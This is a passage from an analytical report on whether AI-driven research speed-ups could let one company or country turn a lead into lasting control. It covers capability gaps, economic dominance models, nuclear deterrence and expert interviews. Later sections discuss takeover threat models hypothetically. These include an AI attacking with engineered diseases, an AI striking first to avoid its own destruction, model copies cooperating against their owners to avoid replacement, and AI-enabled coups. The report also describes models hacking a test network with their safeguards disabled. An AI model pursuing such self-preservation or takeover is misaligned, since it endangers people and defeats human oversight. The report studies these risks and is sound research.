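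A compute bottleneck would keep the number of experiments flat, but a flat number does not prove that progress was flat. Researchers may be running larger or better-chosen experiments, which a count would not show. OpenAI may also use its agents differently from Anthropic. Still, the figures are a reason to doubt that large gains in coding carry over to research as a whole.

Agents' skills are also uneven. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running trained models). A project that needs both kinds of work therefore still depends on people.

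Some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on agents. By dprkay's reading of OpenAI's graph, a researcher at the company's 90th percentile of usage was using about $7,500 worth a day in August, roughly twice as much as five weeks earlier. dprkay thinks that even if the real cost to OpenAI is a tenth of that, the company can afford only a few more doublings without large gains in efficiency.

Revenue is closer to a measure of useful output, since customers pay for what models can do, but combined revenue can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early figures for 2026. OpenAI had been growing threefold to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and the total accelerated largely because Anthropic's share of it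 grew.

### When a speed-up becomes a runaway

The Anthropic data are strong evidence against the view that AI gives research only a modest boost. They are weaker evidence for a hard takeoff over a gradual one, because AI would speed up AI research in both. If the pace of research doubled once and then stayed constant, that would not be a hard takeoff.

Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three links. A more capable model supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. The METR report made Davidson much more confident in the link from capability to labour, because labour seems to have grown enormously while the index rose by only about two years of normal progress. The report changed his view of the link from labour to total effort only slightly, since computing power could still become a bottleneck.

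Estimates of how much research effort improves capability depend on how the other evidence is interpreted. If AI did not cause the speed-up, and hiring and computing power for experiments did not speed up either, the remaining explanation is that a given amount of research effort now produces more progress than before. That too would strengthen the loop. Davidson considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before the report but thinks "it could still go either way".

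The published figures cannot yet show whether the speed-up is growing. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of that report. Brinsa recounts that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's documents for later models gave estimates of at least 1.5 and then about 1.7, before METR arrived at 1.9.

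Those numbers fall and then rise, more likely because the methods differ than because the pace changed. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding newer internal models to the index. A growing speed-up would produce newer models that score above the old trend line, but the increase is much smaller than METR's confidence interval, so it could easily be noise.

Continued acceleration would also be hard to detect at first. The current AECI trend is about 29 points a year. If that pace stays constant, the index will gain 7.3 points in the next three months and 14.5 in six. If instead the pace doubles again with every further 29 points, repeating the past year's pattern, the index will gain 8 points in three months and 17.8 in six. The three-month difference of 0.7 points is less than half the gap that dprkay found between models that seemed to be two versions of the same system. The six-month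 difference of 3.3 points would be easier to detect if Anthropic kept the benchmarks and the method the same.

The cause of any further rise in pace matters as much as its size. A company can raise its pace for a while by hiring faster, buying more chips or spending more on agents, but the rise will last only while the company can fund it. With runaway feedback, the pace would keep rising while staff, chips and spending grew no faster than before, because each new model would get more research out of the same resources. To check this, outsiders would need the company's figures for all of those inputs, along with its capability index, for several successive generations of models.

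## Measurements of the distance between the leader and its rivals

A faster pace of research would help Anthropic dominate only if its rivals did not also speed up. The scenario's second claim is that the leader's advantage grows faster than others can catch up. Researchers measure that advantage either in time, as the number of months since the leader was as capable as the follower is now, or in capability, as the difference between the two on the same day. A lead can shrink on one measure while it grows on the other.

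### The leading companies

At the end of April 2026, four American companies were almost level on the Epoch index. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The plausible range for GPT-5.5 Pro extended down to 155.8, so OpenAI may not have been ahead.

By October, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was slightly behind at 166, the closest Google had been to the frontier since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That put Anthropic eight points above Gemini 4 Argon, but Anthropic's previous Fable model had also scored 166, and a comparison made just after a company's release tends to favor that company.

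The time those eight points represent depends on the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would be about seven months of progress. But the best public score rose from 159 in late April to 174 in early November, nearly twice that rate. At the faster rate, eight points is less than four months of progress.

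Which company leads depends on the ranking. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, the investor Benaich (2026) described a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in which Anthropic led on one composite index and Google led on a ranking of models by which answers people prefer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between top models had been shrinking.

### Closed and open-weight models

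Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own chips, so the best of these models set a minimum for what a well-equipped rival can have. Epoch AI measured how far they trailed the leading closed models from January to late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for errors in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

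Open models lagged by an average of four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The lag rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score outright. The average gap in capability was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI thinks these figures may be too low, partly because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot practise on. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. Some of that difference may arise because people who run private tests often use outside hosting services that can make open models perform worse.

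More recent estimates vary with the skill measured. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten. Its later report, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that the Kimi model, released in October, performed about as well as a Claude model from June on three simulated networks. The report concludes that the gap has broadly held.

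*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. It uses a different set of benchmarks for each era, because developers eventually master any test, which then no longer distinguishes their models. The paper found that a closed model jumps ahead at the start of an era and that other developers then work out how it was done. The time open models took to match each era's first closed model halved from one era to the next.

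Three eras give only two halvings, which is little to extrapolate from. The catch-up time also measures progress toward a fixed target. By the time an open model matches the first agent, the leading company has usually released something better, so the catch-up time could keep falling while open models stay just as far behind the current leader.

### The United States and China

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between American and Chinese models partly overlaps with the gap between closed and open-weight models. Epoch AI found that American companies had developed every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

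In the spring, CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In June, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched the overall level of an OpenAI model from six months earlier, and CAISI found its cyber abilities similar to those of a Claude model from four months earlier.

Kimi K3 then appeared to close the gap in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites and apps. CAISI found it much weaker at cyberattacks, but used a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so the size of the gap there is uncertain. The contrast still shows how much an estimate depends on the skill being tested.

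Some reports give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the difference in performance fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) had already described a fall from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so these figures can hardly belong to one continuous series.

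The percentage-point gap between models also shrinks as a test gets too easy. If two models score 60% and 80%, and their successors score 96% and 98%, the gap has fallen from 20 points to two, even though the better model makes half as many mistakes as its rival in both cases.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that the lag could grow again, to nine months, because of export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models.

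### Internal and released models

All these figures compare models that outsiders can test, but there is no comparable public series for models that companies keep internal. The most direct method would be to compare the dates when a company's staff and its customers start using a model. METR could see when Anthropic's staff started using a model, but measuring the trend would require both dates for several generations of models at several companies.

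Epoch AI says withheld models are another reason its estimate of the lag may be too short. Its data include an unreleased Google DeepMind system for mathematics that has no score on the index. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so the best model in use was not public.

Delaying a model's release hides part of the lead only if the leader waits longer than its followers. Suppose a follower's public model is four months behind the leader's, and the leader uses each model internally for three months before releasing it, while the follower does so for one. The follower is then six months behind. If both waited three months, the actual lag would be four months, the same as the public lag.

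### Computing power

Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. China's own chip production will not close that gap soon. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Companies can use chips located in other countries. Anthropic cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in Southeast Asian data centres, so Chinese developers may have more computing power than is located in China. American companies also compete with one another, and if three of them divided the whole American share equally, each would have 24% of the world's total.

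A lead in chips can also disappear quickly. The computing power added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth is steady and old chips stay in use, chips installed in the past year provide about 60% of all computing power. A company that dominated purchases two years ago could therefore be far behind now.

Estimates for single training runs show only part of the difference in computing power between developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, which came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months later. Grok 4 scored slightly lower than GPT-5, although xAI used more than seven times as much computing power to train Grok 4. Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. If they are roughly right, more computing power has not reliably produced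 a lead.

### How months and capability move apart

The capability gap between a leader and a follower can grow even when the lag in months stays constant. If the follower stays four months behind while the pace of progress doubles for both, the gap grows to eight months of progress at the earlier pace.

The follower's acceleration determines how both measures change. In the table below, the follower starts four months behind and the leader's pace doubles on 1 January. By the end of the year, the leader has made progress that would have taken 24 months at the old pace.

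| Follower's pace | Capability gap at year's end, in months of old progress | Lag at year's end, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 16 | 8 |
| Rises by half on 1 January | 10 | 5 |
| Doubles on 1 May | 8 | 4 |
| Doubles on 1 January | 4 | 2 |

The lag stays constant only in the third case, in which the follower speeds up when it reaches the level at which the leader sped up. A follower might speed up sooner by renting the leader's models for its own research, as in the last case. It might speed up less if it has too few chips to run AI researchers and experiments.

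*How far behind is open-source AI?* puts GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind by date, because it matches a closed model released that much earlier. But by the time GLM-5.2 was released, the best closed model scored 60, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2.

The halving of catch-up time that Cloutier and colleagues found may also be less of a gain than it seems. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year, compared with six for other models. If open models also improve about twice as fast as before, halving the catch-up time leaves them about as far behind in capability at the start of each era as they used to be.

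If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, a rival that stays the same number of months behind Anthropic will soon be twice as far behind in capability. A constant lag in months is therefore not evidence against the scenario.

### Diffusion and secrecy

Leads have stayed short partly because developers read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and study one another's products. Skilled researchers are also spread across countries. CFR's *AI's Economic Winners* reports that about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones.

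A rival can also train a model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect such answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did poorly on cyberattacks. A model trained this way may learn only the skills shown in the copied answers.

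Chips spread through purchases and smuggling. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Anthropic thinks closing off access to smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation could extend the American lead from several months to between 12 and 24 months. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, so its estimate deserves some caution.

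A leader can widen its lead mainly by keeping its best model for its own research. The model then speeds up only the leader's work, and rivals cannot copy its answers. But the leader gives up revenue that would have paid for chips, so it needs investors or a government willing to cover the cost. A leader with more chips than its rivals can also widen its lead by running more experiments and more AI researchers.

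Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about whether diffusion would keep up with a takeoff. Kokotajlo argues that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If one country's technology advanced 100 times as fast as normal, foreign engineers would still need months to take apart a new product, and the product would be obsolete before they could copy it. Leaks would also become rarer once AI systems did the research, because no employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team.

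Davidson thinks that stopping the technology from spreading would take a large, coordinated effort, such as a coup by a small group or action by a determined bloc of countries led by the United States. AI that speeds up invention should speed up copying at least as much, because a copier starts with clues that the inventor lacked. He also thinks that technology spreads more through publishing and product sales than through spying, and companies would have strong reasons to keep selling abroad.

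Much of this disagreement came from different assumptions about the follower. Kokotajlo pictured people without AI assistance trying to copy superhuman AI, while Davidson assumed followers would have good AI of their own. Kokotajlo accepted that copying could be almost 100 times as fast if other countries had comparable systems. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead during a very fast intelligence explosion might leave followers' AI too weak to catch up while the explosion lasted. Both positions therefore depend on how capable the follower's AI is at the time, which a lag in months does not measure.

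### What pulling away would look like

Current data do not show one developer widening its lead over the others. Anthropic has the latest record on the Epoch index, but it shared the top score with OpenAI a few weeks earlier, and Google is close behind. Open-weight and Chinese models have mostly stayed three to eight months behind, and that gap has neither grown nor shrunk steadily.

A single wide gap would not change this, because gaps have opened at the start of each era and then closed. The gap is most informative just after a follower releases a new model, when it should be smallest. If the nearest rival came within four points of the leader with one model, but only within eight with the next and 16 with the one after, the timing of releases could not explain the widening. The evidence would be stronger if the rival had as many chips as the leader.

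Public scores could miss such a change or even show the opposite. If the leader stopped releasing its best models, rivals would appear to catch up with it while they were falling further behind. Outside evaluators would need to test the strongest internal models at several companies at the same time and repeat the comparison over several generations.

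## Studies of how a lead could become control over everyone else

A developer could get years ahead of its rivals and still control only its own products. The scenario also requires the leader to turn its lead into control over everyone else, and to keep that control. Researchers cannot test either step directly, so they have modelled how economies might diverge, argued about what military dominance would require, and measured some of the abilities needed for a takeover.

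### RAND's model of economic dominance

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models competition between a leader and a follower, each of which could be a country or a group of allies. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if its lead reinforces itself so strongly that nothing the follower can afford to do will restore the balance in time. This is a weaker condition than a decisive strategic advantage, because a much richer country may still be unable to give orders to a poorer one.

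The model follows three gaps between the two sides: the quality of their AI (T), how much work they have AI do (D), and how much hardware they have to run it on (H). It assumes that AI can do any human job and stays under its owners' control. Leaving out the leader's temporary head start, the gaps change as follows:

dT/dt = s · T + u · D

dD/dt = v · T − d · D

dH/dt = m · Y − h · H

Y is the gap in income, which grows with the other gaps. Each gap is a logarithm, so when T doubles, a leader whose AI was twice as good as the follower's now has AI that is four times as good. The constants d and h measure how quickly the follower closes the gaps in deployment and hardware. The constant u measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely, v measures how much improvements in AI increase its use, and m measures how much extra income goes into hardware. If s is negative, the follower copies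 technology faster than the leader's better AI can extend the lead.

A temporary lead can become self-sustaining in three ways:

- **Intelligence explosion.** If s is positive, better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than copying helps the follower, and any lead in technology grows.
- **Deployment flywheel.** The leader improves its AI by using it, then uses it more because it is better. The lead grows if u · v is larger than |s| · d, even though technology keeps spreading to the follower.
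- **Hardware moat.** When a shortage of hardware limits how much AI each side can use, H takes the place of D in the first equation. The leader spends its extra income on hardware, which brings more use, better AI and more income. The lead grows if u · m is larger than |s| · (h − m).

Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink by about 20% a year on their own, so that |s| · d is 0.04. If u and v are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the lead grows. The follower therefore catches up when technology spreads quickly and the leader gains little from experience or reinvestment. Slow investment mostly only delays the point at which the leader pulls away.

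Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges and head starts of 3 to 24 months. The lead kept growing in about 80% of the runs, and in about half of all runs the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start widened the final gap but hardly changed how often the follower caught up.

These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend mostly on the range Sytsma chose for s. Sytsma sampled s evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in about 62.5% of the runs, and a positive s makes the lead grow whatever the other values are.

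The comparison between mechanisms is more useful. An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Roughly 1,500 runs must have had a negative s, and only 82 of them reached that gap, nearly all through the hardware moat. In this model, extreme dominance is possible but uncommon without runaway AI research.

It is also slow. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to the hundredfold gap of about ten years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 without one, although some runs took only three years. The upper limit on s partly explains this. Sytsma assumed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, but that only a quarter of the speed-up would remain as a gap after the follower copied what it could. If the leader kept all of it, the limit would be about 2 instead of 0.5. The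 model therefore leaves out the fastest takeoffs.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. A strong package of restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and ability to learn from deployment prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the cases with one. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets prevented that gap in at most 19% of the cases without an explosion and 1% of the cases with one.

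The model keeps its constants fixed, although copying might become easier as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that the lead could then level off at a very large size instead of growing forever. The model also leaves out alliances and measures income rather than military power.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson examined a similar route to dominance in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025). A country that grew until it produced nearly all of the world's output might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone.

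When two countries grow at the same steady percentage, their relative sizes stay the same. Davidson argues that this would change once AI and robots could do all work, because a country could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. Each country's growth rate would rise with its size. His illustration uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k · Y₀ · t)

where Y₀ is a country's initial output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output. Suppose one country is twice as large as another and grows by 2% a year, while the smaller one grows by 1%. After 40 years the larger country is six times the size of the smaller, and after 49 years it is about 50 times the size.

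Output in this equation becomes infinite after 50 years, which is impossible in a real economy. Davidson's argument requires only that output eventually double every couple of years or faster, and he thinks advanced technology could shorten the doubling time to weeks. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

If other countries trade with one another, a country or bloc can outgrow them only if it starts with more than half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter, so the others would together form a larger economy and outgrow it. Davidson thinks a leader in AI could reach the required share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

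No country makes everything it needs, and cutting off trade would be expensive. American chip production, for example, depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. But if a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, a country that had produced more than half of the world's output would still produce more than half. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms. If its economy was doubling every year, it would soon make up the loss.

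Davidson finds the spread of technology a much stronger objection. American AI systems would be most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and workers, most of which are in other countries. An American company might sell a German manufacturer instructions for building advanced robots, and those robots would then build more in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block such sales and accept slower growth at home.

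A bloc that outgrew everyone else would also set a precedent for its own members. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join the first group. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

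He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it stopped this spread, but he is unsure whether any country would. Sytsma's model depends on a similar unknown, since s is positive only if the leader improves its AI faster than the follower can copy it. Neither analysis covers whether a country that was falling behind would go to war while it still could.

### What overcoming nuclear deterrence would take

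A country with nuclear weapons can threaten to destroy the leader's cities no matter how small its own economy becomes. To control such a country against its will, the leader would have to be able to prevent such an attack.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects the views of people who think superintelligence would make it possible to turn a lead into control over everyone else. They predict weapons that nobody has built, including cyberattacks that disable an opponent's ability to retaliate, huge swarms of drones and much better missile defences. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, suggests that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

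Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain how AI could weaken nuclear deterrence more gradually. Deterrence works because some of a country's weapons would survive a surprise attack. AI might help an attacker find hidden missiles and submarines, and fast autonomous weapons might destroy them or their command centres before anyone could respond.

An attacker would need extraordinary reliability. Suppose the defender has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. On average two warheads would get through, and the chance of stopping all 200 would be only 13%. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance of stopping each one. An attack on the command system could avoid this problem by disabling every weapon at once, but a single failure could leave them all usable.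 The attacker also could not test such an attack on the real system without revealing it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect countries that fear losing their weapons to put them closer to immediate launch. That would make a first strike more dangerous for the attacker. The fear could arise even if the attacker's new abilities were imaginary. The leader might still get its way without a strike if the weaker country preferred a deal to a war neither side would survive.

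War games can explore how governments might behave in such a crisis. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, who had language models make decisions for simulated countries and found worrying tendencies toward nuclear escalation. Those models are now obsolete, and the study examined whether crises escalate, not whether a country with better AI could win. An exercise about future AI has a more basic limit, because its organisers must decide in advance what the AI can do. If they let it find every submarine, the players' choices may show how governments would react, but they aren't evidence that AI could find the submarines.

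### A test of cyberattack

Tests can measure some of the abilities on these lists. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports how three OpenAI models performed against a simulated company network called Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the missing run to an unrelated infrastructure problem. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

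The institute had reviewed the network's security design and not planted a way in, but it switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

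### A follower one step behind

The leader's rivals would keep improving their own capabilities, so a superintelligent AI that could defeat today's armies might not defeat the rivals it actually faced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this by numbering successive levels of AI capability. An actor with level 30 might easily defeat one with level 15 but not one with level 29. There may be no single level that gives its owner a decisive advantage over the level just below, so the leader may need to be many levels ahead.

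This objection is strongest if takeoff is gradual. In a hard takeoff, a follower that stayed only four months behind could still be ten levels behind. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how fast research moves and how soon the follower speeds up too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a country could quickly build enough weapons, even with a large technical lead. They cite Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought AI was unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. If military strength depends on large numbers of drones and other weapons, a country with brilliant designs still has to manufacture what it designs, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software.

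A follower could also steal the leader's model. A common scale of AI company security has five levels, and only the highest would stop the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the companies at level 2 or 3 and expect the higher levels to take much longer than a few months to reach. A thief would still need enough chips and skill to use the model.

If theft failed, the follower could sabotage the leader's data centres or bomb them. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed turning this threat into a system of deterrence, in which each state expects its rivals to disable any project that gets close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could delay the leader but probably not stop it permanently. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will eventually stop needing large data centres that an enemy could target. Better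 defences could also rule out quiet sabotage, leaving only missile strikes, which would be much riskier.

A very fast takeoff favours the leader here too, because it leaves the follower less time to act. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that speed also makes the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI. In that case no human group would have a decisive strategic advantage, although the AI itself might.

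### When one offensive ability might be enough

The leader may not need to be better at everything. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala imagined an AI that is far ahead only in biological warfare and moderately skilled in production and logistics. It attacks human society with engineered diseases, then uses legally purchased drone factories to build its own infrastructure and take over abandoned facilities.

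Sotala cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argues that attackers often benefit from new technology first, and that a defender has to stop every attack because an attacker needs only one success. Schneier adds that society usually wins anyway, because most attackers cannot do enough damage to destroy it.

How large an advantage an attacker needs depends on what it wants to preserve. People avoid spreading diseases that could infect them, but an AI would not have that reason for restraint. An AI that relied on human-run power stations, however, could not kill their operators without losing its electricity. One that valued the lives of existing people would need a gentler method, and probably greater ability. As people automate more of the economy, an AI would depend on fewer people, so the same offensive skill could become more dangerous.

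Sotala adds that an AI expecting its own destruction might attack before it was sure it could rebuild. An attack could therefore be catastrophic without giving the AI lasting control. His argument shows that a takeover may not require a hard takeoff, but it does not establish that any single weapon would be enough against governments also using AI for defence.

### Seizing power from within

A small group could take over a country that already leads in AI instead of building its own lead. In a traditional coup, the plotters need soldiers, police and officials to follow their orders, and the coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems do most of these people's work, the plotters mainly need to control the systems' instructions.

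In the Forethought post, Davidson connects this possibility to economic dominance. A group that had seized the American government could use obedient AI to run it and much of the economy. The group could then block the sales that spread technology abroad, even if most companies and voters wanted to trade.

Automation could have a similar effect inside an AI company. When thousands of people do the research, many of them can notice a secret project and quit or tell others about it. If AI does the research, a few executives might be the only people who know its purpose. The executives would still need to avoid or overcome their own government.

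Davidson considers whether such a company could outgrow the world by itself. It would first need a monopoly on the most capable AI, which it might protect by buying most of the available chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging competitors. It would then need to acquire more than half of the world's factories, machines and other physical capital before another company caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of such capital. If the company acquired $1 trillion of it and doubled its holdings every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If each doubling took a year, the company would need almost nine years to overtake the rest of the world.

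Davidson originally expected a doubling time of about a year and thought the company would probably fail. He later added that faster doubling was more plausible if a software intelligence explosion came first. The plan also requires the government to let a private company build industrial power that it could turn into military power, and Davidson expects the government to have strong reasons to intervene.

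A group that carried out a successful coup would control only one country and would still face foreign rivals with nuclear weapons. A coup is therefore most relevant to the scenario if that country is already far ahead, or if other countries depend on AI systems that the group secretly controls.

### What would make control last

An economic lead might fade once technology approached its limits, because the leader would run out of new discoveries and other countries could slowly copy the old ones. Davidson thinks that resources in space could make the lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would have far more energy than everyone on Earth combined. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, it would keep that share even after others caught up in technology.

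The same resources might also turn a modest lead into an overwhelming one, if the first country to reach them could take nearly everything. Davidson leaves open whether it could. Other countries would have good reason to prevent this while they still had the power to.

A dominant power could also protect itself more directly by forcing every other AI project to stop. Amadori and colleagues describe this as a way to make dominance permanent, but they note that the winning state could still lose control through a split among its rulers, a coup or a failure of its AI systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that an AI system might become dangerous long after its first safe use, because the system and the people who control it will change.

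A regime with even a 1% chance of losing control each year has only a 37% chance of lasting a century. To have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need to keep the yearly risk to about 0.01%. AI surveillance and rulers that never die might reduce the risk, but there is no record from which to estimate risks this small.

### Whether copies would act as one

If a regime relied on millions of copies of one AI model, its stability would depend partly on whether the copies all worked toward the same goal. As Grace pointed out, copies with different owners would not necessarily act together. But they may have a reason to cooperate against all their owners if they care more about some outcome of their own, such as avoiding replacement by a newer model, than about their owners' goals.

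To act as a single agent, copies of an AI would need more than shared goals. They would also need to communicate, or at least to predict one another well enough to coordinate without communicating. They would have to recognise when to act, and none could give the plan away. Developers could test part of this by giving copies conflicting instructions and a hidden opportunity to cooperate. A failure to take that opportunity would be reassuring only if the copies had not realised they were being tested.

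Copies can also fail together without coordinating. Suppose a ruler uses ten unrelated AI systems as guards, and a plotter has a 10% chance of deceiving each one independently. The chance of deceiving all ten is one in ten billion. If the guards are copies of one model and the same trick works on all of them or none, the chance is 10%. A ruler who replaced many independent people with one obedient model would have fewer potential traitors, but a single flaw in the model could bring down the regime.

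## Expert surveys, forecasts and market prices

None of these studies gives a probability for the whole scenario. People who want one usually turn to experts, who can combine many kinds of evidence, or to financial markets, where traders lose money on wrong forecasts.

### Interviews with AI researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The team invited 182 people, whom it found through conference workshops, professional contacts, earlier participants' recommendations, and papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement. This method favours people who already think the subject is worth discussing.

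The interviewers asked whether participants expected an intelligence explosion, but the study does not count the answers. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 of the transcripts contain doubts about explosive growth, mostly because of limits such as scarce computing power or data. Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The most common worry was that it would make every other AI risk worse, so these 20 answers should not be read as predictions of a hard takeoff.

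Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss recursive self-improvement, while one PhD student said that academics who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Each side had an explanation for the other's view. A researcher who had worked at a leading company said people there had seen many arguments against fast progress turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors, and some company researchers acknowledged that people who believe in fast progress are more likely to take jobs there. Interviewing the same people before and after they joined a company would help separate what they learned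 there from what they already believed. The groups were also so small that a few different interviewees could have changed the pattern.

The interviews also covered whether a leader would keep its best models to itself. Of the 20 participants with a clear view on this, ten expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. The usual reasons given for keeping models internal were to avoid helping competitors and to save scarce chips for research, while the usual reason for release was the need for revenue.

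### Forecasts after METR's report

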